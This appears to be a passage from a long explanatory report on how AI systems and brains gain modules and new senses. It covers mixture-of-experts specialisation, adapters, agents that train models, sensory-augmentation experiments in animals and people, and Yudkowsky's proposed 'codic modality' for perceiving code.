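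Developers have steadily increased the number of experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 per layer for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2, all Chinese models that anyone can download. A single layer of Kimi-K2 therefore has more experts than there are areas in Glasser's map of the human cortex, counting both hemispheres. If each expert were a module, machines would already have far more modules than people.

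### What the experts specialise in

But experts often specialise in kinds of words rather than in subjects or skills. Wang, Bhagia and Min sorted tokens into 32 groups according to which experts a standard model used for them. Typical groups were prepositions, proper names, and definite articles such as "the". A sentence about medicine and a sentence about football both contain prepositions, so the model uses its preposition experts for both.

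Researchers disagree about how specialised experts are. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model write descriptions of hundreds of experts and then tested whether the descriptions predicted when each expert would be active. They conclude that a typical expert does a small, definite job, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), rather than specialising in a broad subject or merely sorting words. Such an expert would count as a very small module in this report's sense.

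Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that people can make sense of most of these patterns. They prove that a router must give similar scores to tokens that the network represents with similar lists of numbers. The experts' apparent specialisation therefore reflects how the rest of the network represents tokens, which is itself hard to understand. A model sometimes used almost the same experts for texts on unrelated subjects while processing the question, then different ones once it began to answer.

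The most useful attempt to settle the dispute examined neurons inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models texts from several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code, and identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the output. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance.

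The neurons for a domain were concentrated in a minority of the experts. When the researchers looked at only the top 1% of neurons, a tenth of the experts held between 53% and 84% of a domain's neurons, depending on the model. But experts typically held neurons for several domains. Experts tended to receive more tokens from domains for which they held unusually many neurons, which explains why other researchers had seen signs of experts for particular subjects. These models do contain specialised machinery, but its boundaries don't match those between experts, so the number of experts is not the number of modules.

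Experts can also specialise by type of input. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, studied three models that process both images and text. Many experts were used much more for one than the other, although the same layers handle both. The models' internal activity for text was still organised more by part of speech than by subject. For images, subject mattered more, and medical scans, mathematical figures and satellite pictures formed separate groups.

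Subject explained the grouping much better than colour or position within the picture did, so the grouping didn't just reflect how the pictures looked. Pictures of related objects also tended to be processed by the same experts even when the objects looked different, as with jellyfish and sea slugs. Across 19,900 pairs of object types, however, the correlation between similarity of meaning and shared experts was only moderate, at 0.38. Marsili and colleagues' results suggest that a network can develop different specialisations for different input channels without anyone specifying them.

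### Experts that can work alone

According to Salatiello, a modular design lets engineers remove a part they don't need, replace a part with a better one, add a new part, or move a part into another system. Removing parts works badly in a standard mixture of experts. If its experts specialise in prepositions and brackets, almost any job needs most of them.

Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO to change this. They reasoned that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so they made each document's tokens share a limited pool of experts during training. The router scores the experts for every token as usual. The model then averages each expert's scores across the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as the pool. Each token uses its own top experts from that pool, and different documents can have different pools. The researchers never label documents by subject,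 such as mathematics or medicine.

They also varied the pool size at random between documents, because a model trained with a single pool size worked poorly at any other. They balanced the use of experts over many documents at once, because balancing over only a few would push each document's tokens towards different experts, the opposite of what they wanted.

To test the result, the researchers chose the most relevant experts for a subject such as physics or history, deleted the others and gave the model questions on that subject. EMO's score fell by about one percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts, and by about three when it kept 12.5%. A standard model with the same design and training data lost about 10 and 15 points. Those losses are large for a small model, since the standard version scored only 42% on one of the tests, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions where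 guessing gets 25%.

When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts EMO used to process them, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health, American politics, and film and book reviews. The change reduced overall ability only slightly, if at all. With all its experts in place, EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five sets of tests, including 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems.

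EMO is good evidence that a network can develop modules for subjects that nobody specified. It doesn't establish how many modules there are, because the researchers chose the number of groups and the pools overlap. It does show that the number of modules in a network depends on its training as well as its number of parts. Two models, each with 128 experts per layer, differed greatly in how modular they were.

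### Adding experts

People can also train a new expert separately and join it to a model, as in Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025). As Wang, Bhagia and Min describe these methods, developers divide the training data into domains such as mathematics and biomedicine, train separate experts on each, and merge them into one mixture of experts. People therefore choose what each module is for. Wang, Bhagia and Min think this is too restrictive, because the domains can be ambiguous and the model may later need one that nobody chose.

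Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extend the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and improves by trial and reward. Each expert goes through all the stages separately, then a short final stage trains the router. They report that updating one expert does not damage the others.

Training a separate expert for each domain saves more training as the number of domains grows. Suppose each domain takes one unit of training, and developers add ten domains one at a time. If they retrain the model on everything so far at each step, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. Ten separate experts take 10 units, plus the training of the router. This matters for a system that would keep acquiring modules, because retraining on everything would need more training with each addition.

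The rest of the model can use what a new expert computes, because the expert's output joins the list of numbers that all the later layers work on. For example, a module that recognised chemical structures could affect how the model planned an experiment. How well this works depends on whether the later layers can use the new information, since they were trained on the old experts' output.

EMO offers an early sign that a module can also be improved outside a model and then put back. Wang, Bhagia and Min took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further by itself, and put it back in place of the originals. The full model improved, though it did not do as well as the group had done alone. This loss is a small coordination cost of the kind Becker and Murphy describe.

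### Adapters

A cheaper way to add a skill is to leave the whole network as it is and attach a small set of new connections called an adapter. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The connections between two layers form a large grid of numbers, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two narrow grids:

W′ = W + B·A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A could have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 65,536 numbers. Training the adapter then adjusts 0.4% as many numbers as training W.

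As with an expert, later layers receive the adapter's effects as part of the signals they already process. But a small adapter can't store a lot, and much of what it does is redirect abilities the model already has. When Marsili and colleagues trained their image models on medicine, mathematics and satellite pictures, they got better results by retraining the experts that were already somewhat specialised in each subject. This was also faster than LoRA, although it changed between 22% and 47% of the model's parameters.

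In the simplest case, a person decides what an adapter is for and collects the training examples, but developers have begun to automate both steps. Text-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, is a network that produces an adapter from a written description of a task. Nobody has to gather examples or train the adapter for the new task, though the network itself must first be trained on many other tasks. It is a simple form of Sotala's module-maker that can make only one kind of module and is probably most reliable for tasks similar to those it learned from.

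*AutoAdapt* (2026) describes a system that finds its own domains in a body of text and trains an adapter for each. Its developers then added a legal domain to the existing 17 by training one more adapter and changing nothing else. Another AI model compared answers to 200 legal questions and preferred the new adapter's answer to the original system's 126 times. This is a real but modest gain, as one would expect from a specialised adapter.

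*CLARE* (2026) presents a robot control model that gains adapters as it learns a series of tasks. For each new task, it adds at most one adapter to each layer that allows them. It trains only the new adapters, so the robot doesn't lose what it has learned. The number of adapters can keep growing, whereas a mixture of experts normally has a fixed number of experts. But only one adapter is active in each layer at a time, so a task that needed two from the same layer together might gain little from having both.

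It may be possible to copy modules between models. *Beyond Learning* (2026) reports that moving a few internal parts of one language model into another recovered much of the first model's ability at a task, without any training. The two models must have the same structure, and their matching parts must be the same size. Models that meet these conditions could share a new module almost as easily as a file.

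### Programs that a model writes

A model can also write an ordinary computer program and run it whenever it is useful. Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft, was an early example. A language model wrote short programs for jobs such as mining or crafting, and the system built a library in which it stored the ones that worked. Later programs could call earlier ones, so the skills in the library became increasingly complicated.

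Here the model designs the module itself. Writing and testing the program takes some computation, but running it afterwards takes very little because the program, such as one that sorts a million records, doesn't use the neural network. The model can also add programs without enlarging the network. Judged by computation alone, this is the easiest way to give a machine thousands of narrow modules.

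The drawback is that a program receives only the input the model gives it and returns only its result, usually as text. The model can't use the steps in between unless the program reports them. In this respect such a program is closer to Fodor's idea of an encapsulated module than anything inside a neural network is. A program that detected faces could report that there are three people in a picture, but the model would not see them any better. Programs also suit jobs with exact rules, such as sorting or arithmetic, much better than jobs such as recognising a voice, for which nobody knows how to write out the rules.

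### Models that train other models

For jobs without exact rules, a system would have to train a new network. AI agents have quickly become much better at this. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) tested whether agents could turn a raw language model, which has only learned to predict text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own versions.

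By October the gap had closed on a similar problem. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a small raw model called Qwen3-4B-Base, 32 processors and no advice about how to improve it. The agents chose the data, wrote and changed the training programs, and decided what to try next. After 104 hours they had raised the model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3. The version from Qwen's developers scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, their version scored 48.2 and the developers' version scored 47.9. The project cost about $12,000.

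The agents could not use a stronger model for help, although stronger models had produced much of the public data they used. They succeeded mostly by combining known methods. All four chose the same training data within the first hour, and they rarely checked whether its answers were correct. This is a weakness in agents that build modules, because copies of the same agent tend to make the same choices, and their modules may have the same faults.

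Athanor's agents made a general-purpose model, as asked. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) is closer to what Sotala had in mind, because it makes small specialist models on request. The user describes a task in ordinary language. The agent then finds or creates training examples, including deliberately confusing ones, sets a target based on how well other systems do, and trains the model.

In both cases the agent produces a separate model rather than a new part of itself. The agent can call this model as a tool and exchange words or data with it, as agents in a team do. To use the model's internal signals, the agent would need a connection, such as a router or an adapter, and further training. CLARE adds parts to itself as new tasks arrive, and Athanor's agents can do the research needed to train a capable model, but neither system does both.

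## When does a new input channel amount to a new sense?

A system that builds its own modules still needs data for them to process, and machines can take in data that human senses don't detect. People can already use much of this data through instruments. Firefighters look for people in smoke with infrared cameras, and astronomers map cold gas with radio telescopes. So it isn't obvious what a machine gains by connecting to the sensor directly.

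### Instruments, borrowed senses and native channels

An instrument converts data into a form that an existing sense can handle. An infrared camera shows a firefighter warm things as bright patches on a screen. The firefighter's visual system then finds the edges and recognises the shapes, using feature detectors that evolved for visible light. This works well because a person has much the same outline in infrared as in daylight. It would work badly for data that don't resemble anything people see, such as a DNA sequence.

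Sensory substitution also sends data through an existing sense, but as a continuous signal that the user learns to interpret while acting on it. In his classic 1969 experiments, Paul Bach-y-Rita used mechanical devices to press visual patterns onto the skin of people who had been blind from birth. According to *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis* (Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis, 2013), this let the participants experience a visual world for the first time. Sensory augmentation uses the same technique for information that no human sense provides, such as the direction of magnetic north.

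A native channel has its own feature detectors, which evolution, design or training has fitted to that kind of data. Pit vipers, boas and pythons have a native channel for infrared. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* explains that heat-sensitive ion channels in their pit organs produce a thermal image of prey and predators. *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications* adds that pythons can overlay this image on the visual one. Only a native channel is a new sensory modality in the full sense. But the boundary is blurred, because long practice with an instrument can also build new feature detectors, as learning to read does.

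### What a display can lose

Information theory sets a limit on every display. Let X be the state of the world, Y the sensor's data, and Z a display made only from Y. The data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A display therefore can't carry more information about the world than the sensor data it is made from. If a camera gives the same reading for two materials, no way of displaying its data will separate them. The limit applies to machines as well, since the later layers of a network can't recover anything about a scene that its sensors missed.

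This is only an upper limit, and a good display can come close to it. The larger loss often comes afterwards, in the eye. Suppose light comes in four bands, and an eye has three kinds of receptor. The first adds the light in bands 1 and 2, the second adds bands 2 and 3, and the third adds bands 3 and 4.

| Surface | Light in bands 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Responses of the three receptors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
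| B | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |

The two surfaces differ in every band but look identical. Practice can't help, because the difference is lost before any signal reaches the brain. A sensor that measures each band separately can distinguish them immediately.

Human eyes have the same problem, because three types of cone can't capture all five to seven dimensions along which natural surfaces vary. A colour screen doesn't solve it, because we see the screen with the same cones. An engineer could show band 1 as red, band 2 as green and band 3 as blue, but would have no colour left for band 4.

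However, a person can look at the bands one after another. In four separate grey pictures, surface A would be brighter in the first and third, and surface B in the second and fourth. The viewer can still get all the information about the surfaces, but more slowly and with more difficulty in combining the pictures. This hardly matters with four bands, but some cameras record a hundred or more, and a hundred bands form 4,950 pairs. Comparing each pair for five seconds would take nearly seven hours for a single scene, and the pattern that distinguishes the surfaces might involve ten bands at once.

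A computer could calculate the right combination of bands and display only that, but someone first has to know which combination to ask for. If a program finds the combination itself, the program perceives and the person reads its report.

Having information is also different from being able to use it. Rearranging the pixels of a photograph by a reversible rule loses no information, but you would be unable to recognise a face in the result, because human vision relies on neighbouring points belonging together. A simple neural network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer would learn equally well from normal photographs and ones rearranged by the same rule, because it starts with no assumption about which pixels are neighbours. Mutual information is the same for both kinds of picture, so it can't measure the network's advantage over human vision on the rearranged ones.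 A machine benefits from a native channel mostly because its detectors suit the data.

### Colour-blind monkeys

The simplest way to extend a sense is to add a sensor and let the existing machinery process its signals. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, did this with adult squirrel monkeys. Some females of this species have three types of cone, but the males have only two and are red–green colour blind. The researchers used a virus, injected behind the retina, to deliver the human gene for the missing pigment. An estimated 15% to 36% of the cones sensitive to medium wavelengths then produced the new pigment as well as their original one.

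The researchers had already trained two of the monkeys on a colour test. A patch of coloured dots appeared in one of three places among grey dots, and a monkey that touched the patch got juice. The dots varied in brightness, so the monkeys could not use brightness to find the patch. For more than a year before treatment, both monkeys failed to tell a certain blue-green and a certain red-violet from grey, however strong the colour.

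The treated monkeys began to succeed about 20 weeks after the injections, and the improvement had lasted more than two years when the researchers published their results. Untreated monkeys continued to fail. But the treated monkeys still needed these colours to be more than two and a half times as strong as the blues and yellows they had always seen.

To check whether the new pigment had only shifted which colours looked grey, Mancuso and colleagues tested other blue-greens that a colour-blind monkey with shifted sensitivity would confuse with grey. The treated monkeys could tell those from grey too. They could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet, so they had gained a new dimension of colour.

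The improvement came at about the time the new pigment reached high levels, with no long period of learning afterwards. Mancuso and colleagues conclude that the brain did not need to rewire itself. They suggest that circuits that already compared short wavelengths with medium ones split into two kinds when some of the medium cones changed. *Plasticity in perception* leaves open how far the monkeys used existing pathways and how far their visual systems recalibrated. The species may also have been unusually well prepared for a third type of cone, since some of its females naturally have three.

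Results in people have been less consistent. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* describes four children, aged 10 to 15, whose cones had not worked since birth. After gene therapy to restore this part of normal human vision, only two of the four showed strong signs of new cone signals in the visual cortex, arranged in the usual map of the visual field.

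In both experiments, the new signals entered a visual system that already had edge detectors, colour comparisons and a map of space. The experiments extended an existing modality with very little change to the brain, but they do not show that a brain could build a modality from nothing.

### Rats with infrared detectors

Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis gave six adult rats a more foreign input, infrared light. They first trained the rats to find which of three ports was lit and poke their noses into it for water. Then they attached an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The electrical pulses sped up, to as many as 400 a second, as a rat came closer to an infrared source or faced it more directly.

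At first the rats poked ports at random and sometimes scratched their faces, as if something had touched their whiskers. All six learned to find the infrared-lit port on more than 70% of trials, taking an average of 26 days. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 93% during training. Without being taught how to search, they began sweeping their heads from side to side to compare readings.

Two controls make the result convincing. When the researchers left the infrared light on but turned off the electrical pulses, accuracy fell from 69% to 8%, below the one in three expected from guessing, because the rats mostly stopped trying. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the pulses at a constant rate, so that the signal indicated only whether infrared was present, so the rats had been using the strength of the signal.

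The new input coexisted with the old one. Of 76 neurons recorded in two of the rats, 63 responded to movement of the whiskers, and 52 of those also responded to the electrical pulses. Thomson, Zea and colleagues later found that rats with the implant could still use their whiskers normally (*Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, 2017).

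The later experiments also show how much it matters how the detectors are connected to the brain. With four detectors connected to different parts of the touch cortex, rats learned a four-choice task in only about four days. When the signals went to the visual cortex instead, rats that had already practised a similar task with visible light typically learned on the first day. Much of that speed seems to come from the practice, since using the visual cortex gave no advantage to rats that hadn't practised.

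The infrared detector may not have given the rats a new sense. In the first experiment, it supplied only a single number at any moment. Accuracy dropped quickly once the ports were less than 60 degrees apart, and the experiment didn't test whether the rats could recognise a shape. Engineers had also done the most important processing by choosing how infrared strength would translate into pulses. The rats learned to use a new channel, but there is little evidence that they developed new feature detectors for it. Thomson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rats perceived infrared as something in the world or learned what an odd feeling in the whiskers meant.

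### A compass belt, infrared lenses and "olo"

People can try a new channel without surgery. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück built the feelSpace belt, which has vibrating motors around the waist. A compass switches on the motor nearest north, so the vibration moves around the body as the wearer turns. In *Beyond sensory substitution*, Nagel and colleagues (2005) had four people wear the belt for six weeks. It improved their performance on some orientation tests, and two reported that their experience of space had changed. König and colleagues (2016) ran a similar seven-week trial with brain scans and found changes in activity in sensory, motor and navigation areas.

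The belt is a very pure form of augmentation. It gives people information they otherwise lack, but not much, since even 32 distinguishable directions amount to only five bits. It also needs almost no feature detection, because the compass finds north, and north is already an invariant that stays fixed when the wearer turns.

In 2025 a team led by Tian Xue at the University of Science and Technology of China reported contact lenses that let people see near-infrared light. Nanoparticles in the lenses absorb infrared and emit visible light. Wearers could detect flashing infrared signals and tell which direction they came from. They did better with their eyes closed, because infrared passes through the eyelids more easily than visible light does. Another version turned three infrared wavelengths into three visible colours. The lenses needed bright infrared sources and scattered the light too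 much to show fine detail.

These lenses are instruments, although people wear them on the eye. Converted infrared reaches the same three types of cone as other light, so a patch that looks green could be a green object or an infrared source. The wearer can tell which by closing their eyes or taking out the lenses, but this again means looking at one band after another.

Other researchers are moving the conversion into the eye. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* describes nanoparticles that attach near the light-sensitive part of the retina and have been tested in mice. *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications* describes tiny gold rods that warm up in infrared light and open heat-sensitive channels in retinal cells. This method produced responses to infrared in blind mice and in post-mortem human retinas. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color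 upconversion expanding human vision* reports a material that turns infrared into blue light strong enough to activate neurons carrying a light-sensitive protein, so far only in the laboratory. All of these methods would still send infrared signals through people's existing visual system.

The colour "olo" is nearly the reverse case, because it comes from a new signal that carries no new information about the world. The cones that respond to medium wavelengths share so much of their range with the other two types that no ordinary light can excite them alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual receptors at population scale*, mapped the cones in a small part of the retina and used a laser to target the medium-wavelength ones individually while tracking eye movements. Five people saw a blue-green they described as more saturated than any natural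 colour, and they had to add white light to it to match the nearest pure spectral colour.

The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo is just a more saturated green. Either way, the human colour system can represent signals that its usual inputs never produce. But seeing olo doesn't help anyone tell two objects apart, because no object produces that signal in the eye.

### Ten bits per second

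If people can learn to use new channels, they could in principle keep adding them, though processing deeper in the brain may be an obstacle. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, however much data the senses collect.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being", by Zheng and Meister, counts how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. A fast typist hits about 10 keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Rubik's cube inspection provides an estimate that doesn't depend on finger speed. People who solve the cube blindfolded inspect it first, and one record holder took about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which is 65 / 5.5, or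 about 12 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

A single cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve can carry about 100 million. Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on about one bit in every hundred million that their senses gather.

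The exact figure depends on what researchers count. Several rates in the table are three to five times higher than 10 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) gives speech a rate of about 39 bits per second counting sounds, but only about 13 counting words. The input is uncertain too. *Vision* (2025) puts the flow from the retina at about eight million bits (one megabyte) per second, and the amount people recognise at about 40 bits per second. The ratio is then 200,000 rather than a hundred million, which is still a severe bottleneck.

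The more important objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, tried to put a number on this. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions, and the body updates them 10 times a second, describing someone's posture takes

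14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This figure overestimates the information, because a knee's position largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later. Zheng and Meister correct for the same kind of predictability when they count one bit per letter of English instead of the 4.7 bits that 26 equally likely letters would need. But the corrected figure could easily still be above 10.

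Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that the 10 bits measure only high-level choices. Turning a face of a Rubik's cube is one such choice, but the measure excludes the many fine adjustments that involve the fingers, muscles and sense of touch. Jiang also points out that the estimates all come from behaviour, so there could be a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, though nobody has measured one.

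Zheng and Meister reply to a related objection, that the brain might absorb far more than people can report. Kittens raised among vertical stripes develop altered visual circuits, but Zheng and Meister calculate that learning this restricted range of angles takes only about two bits. The example is a weak basis for a general conclusion, because a statistic as simple as a range of angles takes few bits to learn. Learning to recognise thousands of faces might take many more.

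The estimate seems sound for deliberate choices, which matter most for someone reading an instrument. A second screen gives the reader more information to choose from, but doesn't let them act on more of it. Zheng and Meister apply the estimate to blindness. For decades, engineers have implanted electrodes in the retina to pass on raw images from a camera, but the patients have remained legally blind. Zheng and Meister think it is better to have a computer recognise the people and objects in a scene and describe them in speech, which needs only a few bits per second.

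Information from a native sense would also have to pass through the bottleneck, but the sense's feature detectors would process it beforehand, in parallel. Human vision lets you notice a face in a crowd this way, without deliberately comparing millions of points of light, and a snake with pit organs presumably notices a warm mouse in much the same way. A good sense selects more useful bits to pass through the bottleneck, even if their number stays the same.

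Machines don't have a fixed limit of 10 bits per second. Programs that play the strategy game StarCraft against people have to be slowed down to keep the contest fair. A machine could also run many copies of the same perceptual system and watch a thousand infrared cameras at once, whereas a person can follow only one conversation in a noisy room.

### Connecting new data to a neural network

A reader of Sotala's draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, suggested that a digital copy of a human brain could feed raw binary data into a suitable group of simulated neurons and let them adapt. The rats give this idea some support for simple signals. Engineers who connect new data to an artificial network usually give it more help, in roughly this order:

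1. They cut the data into units. An image becomes small square patches, a recording becomes short stretches of time, and a spectrum becomes groups of neighbouring wavelengths.
2. They encode each unit as a vector, a list of numbers of the length that the rest of the network uses.
3. They train the network on the new data together with other data, so that it learns how the two relate.

The simplest encoder multiplies the numbers in a unit by a grid of adjustable weights:

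v = W·x + p.

Here x is the unit, W is the grid, p marks the unit's position, and v is the vector produced. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in four bands contains 1,024 numbers, which W might turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts W along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to decide in advance which features matter.

For the two surfaces that the three-receptor eye confused, a useful feature would be

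band 1 − band 2 + band 3 − band 4.

It equals 2 for surface A and −2 for surface B. A network trained to tell such surfaces apart could learn these weights in its first layer. Later layers could use the result, as corner detectors use the output of edge detectors.

The training task matters as much as the encoder. One common method is to hide some of the units and train the network to predict them from the rest. If an infrared picture and an ordinary photograph show the same street, the network can use one to predict hidden parts of the other. Learning that a hot engine goes with the shape of a car improves those predictions. This requires data from both channels about the same things. Without such pairs, a network might process each kind of data well but never connect them.

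Engineers can also take shortcuts that resemble the ways of giving people new inputs. They can turn infrared data into an ordinary colour picture and give it to a network trained on photographs. The network then has an instrument, and loses any information that three colours can't show. Or they can train a new encoder and leave the rest of the network unchanged, so the old layers have to work with the new signals, as the monkeys' visual system did. This takes less computation and is often good enough, but training all the layers together gives the network the best chance of developing a native channel.

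AION-1, a model for astronomy, uses the full method. Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five sky surveys. The data include images, spectra and single measurements such as brightness. A separate encoder turns each type of data into tokens, and one network learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones, whatever their type. Researchers can then use the network's internal vectors for many tasks, such as estimating a galaxy's properties or sorting galaxies by shape.

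AION-1 can also predict a star's detailed spectrum from a coarse one. The extra detail comes from other stars in its training data, so this doesn't violate the data processing inequality. If a star is unlike all of those, the coarse spectrum may not show the difference, and the predicted detail could be wrong.

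## Would a machine with a sense for code program better than people?

People can read program code, but only slowly, a few lines at a time, and they overlook mistakes that are in plain view. Yudkowsky proposed a codic cortex, or codic modality, to overcome these limits, and predicted how it would affect a machine's programming. AI systems have since become strong programmers, so we can compare his prediction with what happened.

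### Seeing code

Yudkowsky (2000) meant the comparison with the visual cortex in *What is a codic cortex?* to be exact. When you look at a knife, your visual system detects an edge, and you think about what a sharp edge is good for only afterwards. Similarly, a codic cortex would see code rather than write it. It might perceive that a program was elegant without having elegance as a goal. Writing would come later, when a mind could use the sense to imagine code the way people picture objects.

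A person reading a program that plays noughts and crosses works out what each line does, then what the lines do together, and eventually how they add up to a game. Unless the program is very small, they lose track of the connections and end up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. A mind with a codic modality would take in as much of the code at once as its working memory allowed, along with the code's features at every level.

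One of Yudkowsky's examples is a common bug, a missing check for null pointers. A pointer gives the location of some data in memory. A null pointer gives no location, so a program that tries to follow one usually crashes. A mind with a codic modality would perceive the missing check as a feature of the code, much as people see an edge as a feature of a picture. If the code also guaranteed that no null pointer could arrive, the mind would perceive that too, and would see that the missing check was harmless.

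Yudkowsky thought that even this was too neat for real perception. He suggested running each line of code on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to build a statistical picture of what it does.

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky added a test based on invariants. The modality should perceive a recursive and an iterative program for the Fibonacci sequence as the same piece of code. Each number in the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, … is the sum of the previous two:

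F(n) = F(n−1) + F(n−2).

A recursive program follows this definition. To find F(30), it runs itself to find F(29) and F(28), and each of those runs starts two more. An iterative program starts with the pair (0, 1) and repeatedly replaces (a, b) with (b, a + b). After 30 steps, the first number is F(30). The two programs look different but always give the same answer, just as a chess pawn looks different when tilted but is still the same pawn.

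Recursive and iterative programs for computing Fibonacci numbers give the same results but differ in speed. To find F(30), the simplest recursive program calls itself about 2.7 million times, while the iterative one takes only 30 steps. A sense that treated the two programs as the same would have to ignore speed or perceive it separately.

No algorithm can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. A sense for code wouldn't have to, just as human vision doesn't have to interpret random dots.

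A more serious difficulty is that code is fragile. A photograph of a wall still shows a wall if you change one point, but changing one character in a program can make it crash or do something else. A sense that ignores small differences could easily miss one that changes what the program does. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this would make a codic modality very hard to design.

### Why Deep Blue had no sense for chess

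Yudkowsky denied that existing programs that process code had a codic modality. A compiler, for example, translates code into instructions for a processor and often makes it run faster. It might do some of the same processing as a codic modality, just as a video game does some of the same processing as the visual cortex. But a modality would be useless by itself. It is part of a larger mind, which forms concepts from what it perceives through the modality.

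Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, searched through possible moves and examined the features of individual positions, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, it did not detect patterns that recurred across its search. Kasparov did not have a sense for chess either. He used ordinary vision and very powerful concepts about what he saw. A spreadsheet is well suited to budgets, but Yudkowsky did not count it as a sense for budgets because it supports neither concepts nor introspection.

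### The prediction

Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter, and then to one with no visual cortex, who has to draw a picture one pixel at a time. He thought programs are so fragile because people write them without a sense for code. He predicted that a mind with this sense, a codic modality, might program better than people even if it had only "relatively primitive general intelligence".

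Yudkowsky did not think AI was close to understanding code. According to him, no AI in 2002 could work out for itself what two versions of a stack have in common. A stack is a list from which the last item added is the first to come out. Programmers can build one from a row of neighbouring memory cells, or from a chain of items that each give the location of the next.

### How people read code

Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, investigated what human programmers use instead. They scanned the brains of 24 adults reading Python, a programming language, and 19 reading ScratchJr, in which young children build animations out of picture blocks. Participants predicted what each program would do and, in other trials, solved similar problems written as ordinary sentences. Someone reading a program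 that adds three numbers has to understand the code and do the sum, so comparing their brain activity with that during a sentence problem about the same sum isolates the reading of code.

Code strongly activated the multiple demand system, the brain's general network for difficult tasks. This system responded more to code than to the matching sentences, in both hemispheres and for both programming languages. The brain's language system responded less to code than to sentences. Its response to ScratchJr code was not reliably stronger than its response to meaningless words.

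Ivanova and colleagues found no region of the multiple demand system that specialised in code. Of its 20 regions, 17 responded more to Python than to sentences, so the work is spread across most of the system. Three regions in the left frontal lobe responded more to Python than to a hard memory task, but the researchers attribute this to the content of the problems. No region responded more to ScratchJr than to the memory task.

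The results fit Yudkowsky's picture of people who reason about code because they can't perceive it, though practice may change this a little. In *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code*, researchers could tell from programmers' brain activity which category of code they were looking at. In several brain areas, this was more accurate for people who were better at sorting programs into categories, so skilled programmers seem to represent code more distinctly. But general-purpose regions could still be processing the code, because a region can carry information about code without specialising in it.

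### Strong programmers without a designed sense

Language models learn to program the same way they learn English, by predicting the next token. Their developers don't build in detectors for null pointers or rules about which programs are equivalent.

This has been enough to produce very good programmers. OpenAI's o3 already outranked almost all human contestants in simulated programming contests, and the agents in the Athanor project wrote the programs that trained another language model. According to *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), current models can usually write correct code in a single attempt, without running it or using other tools.

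A machine therefore doesn't need a designed codic modality to program better than most people. But it might have developed a codic modality during training. If it did, it should pass the Fibonacci test.

### Recognising equivalent programs

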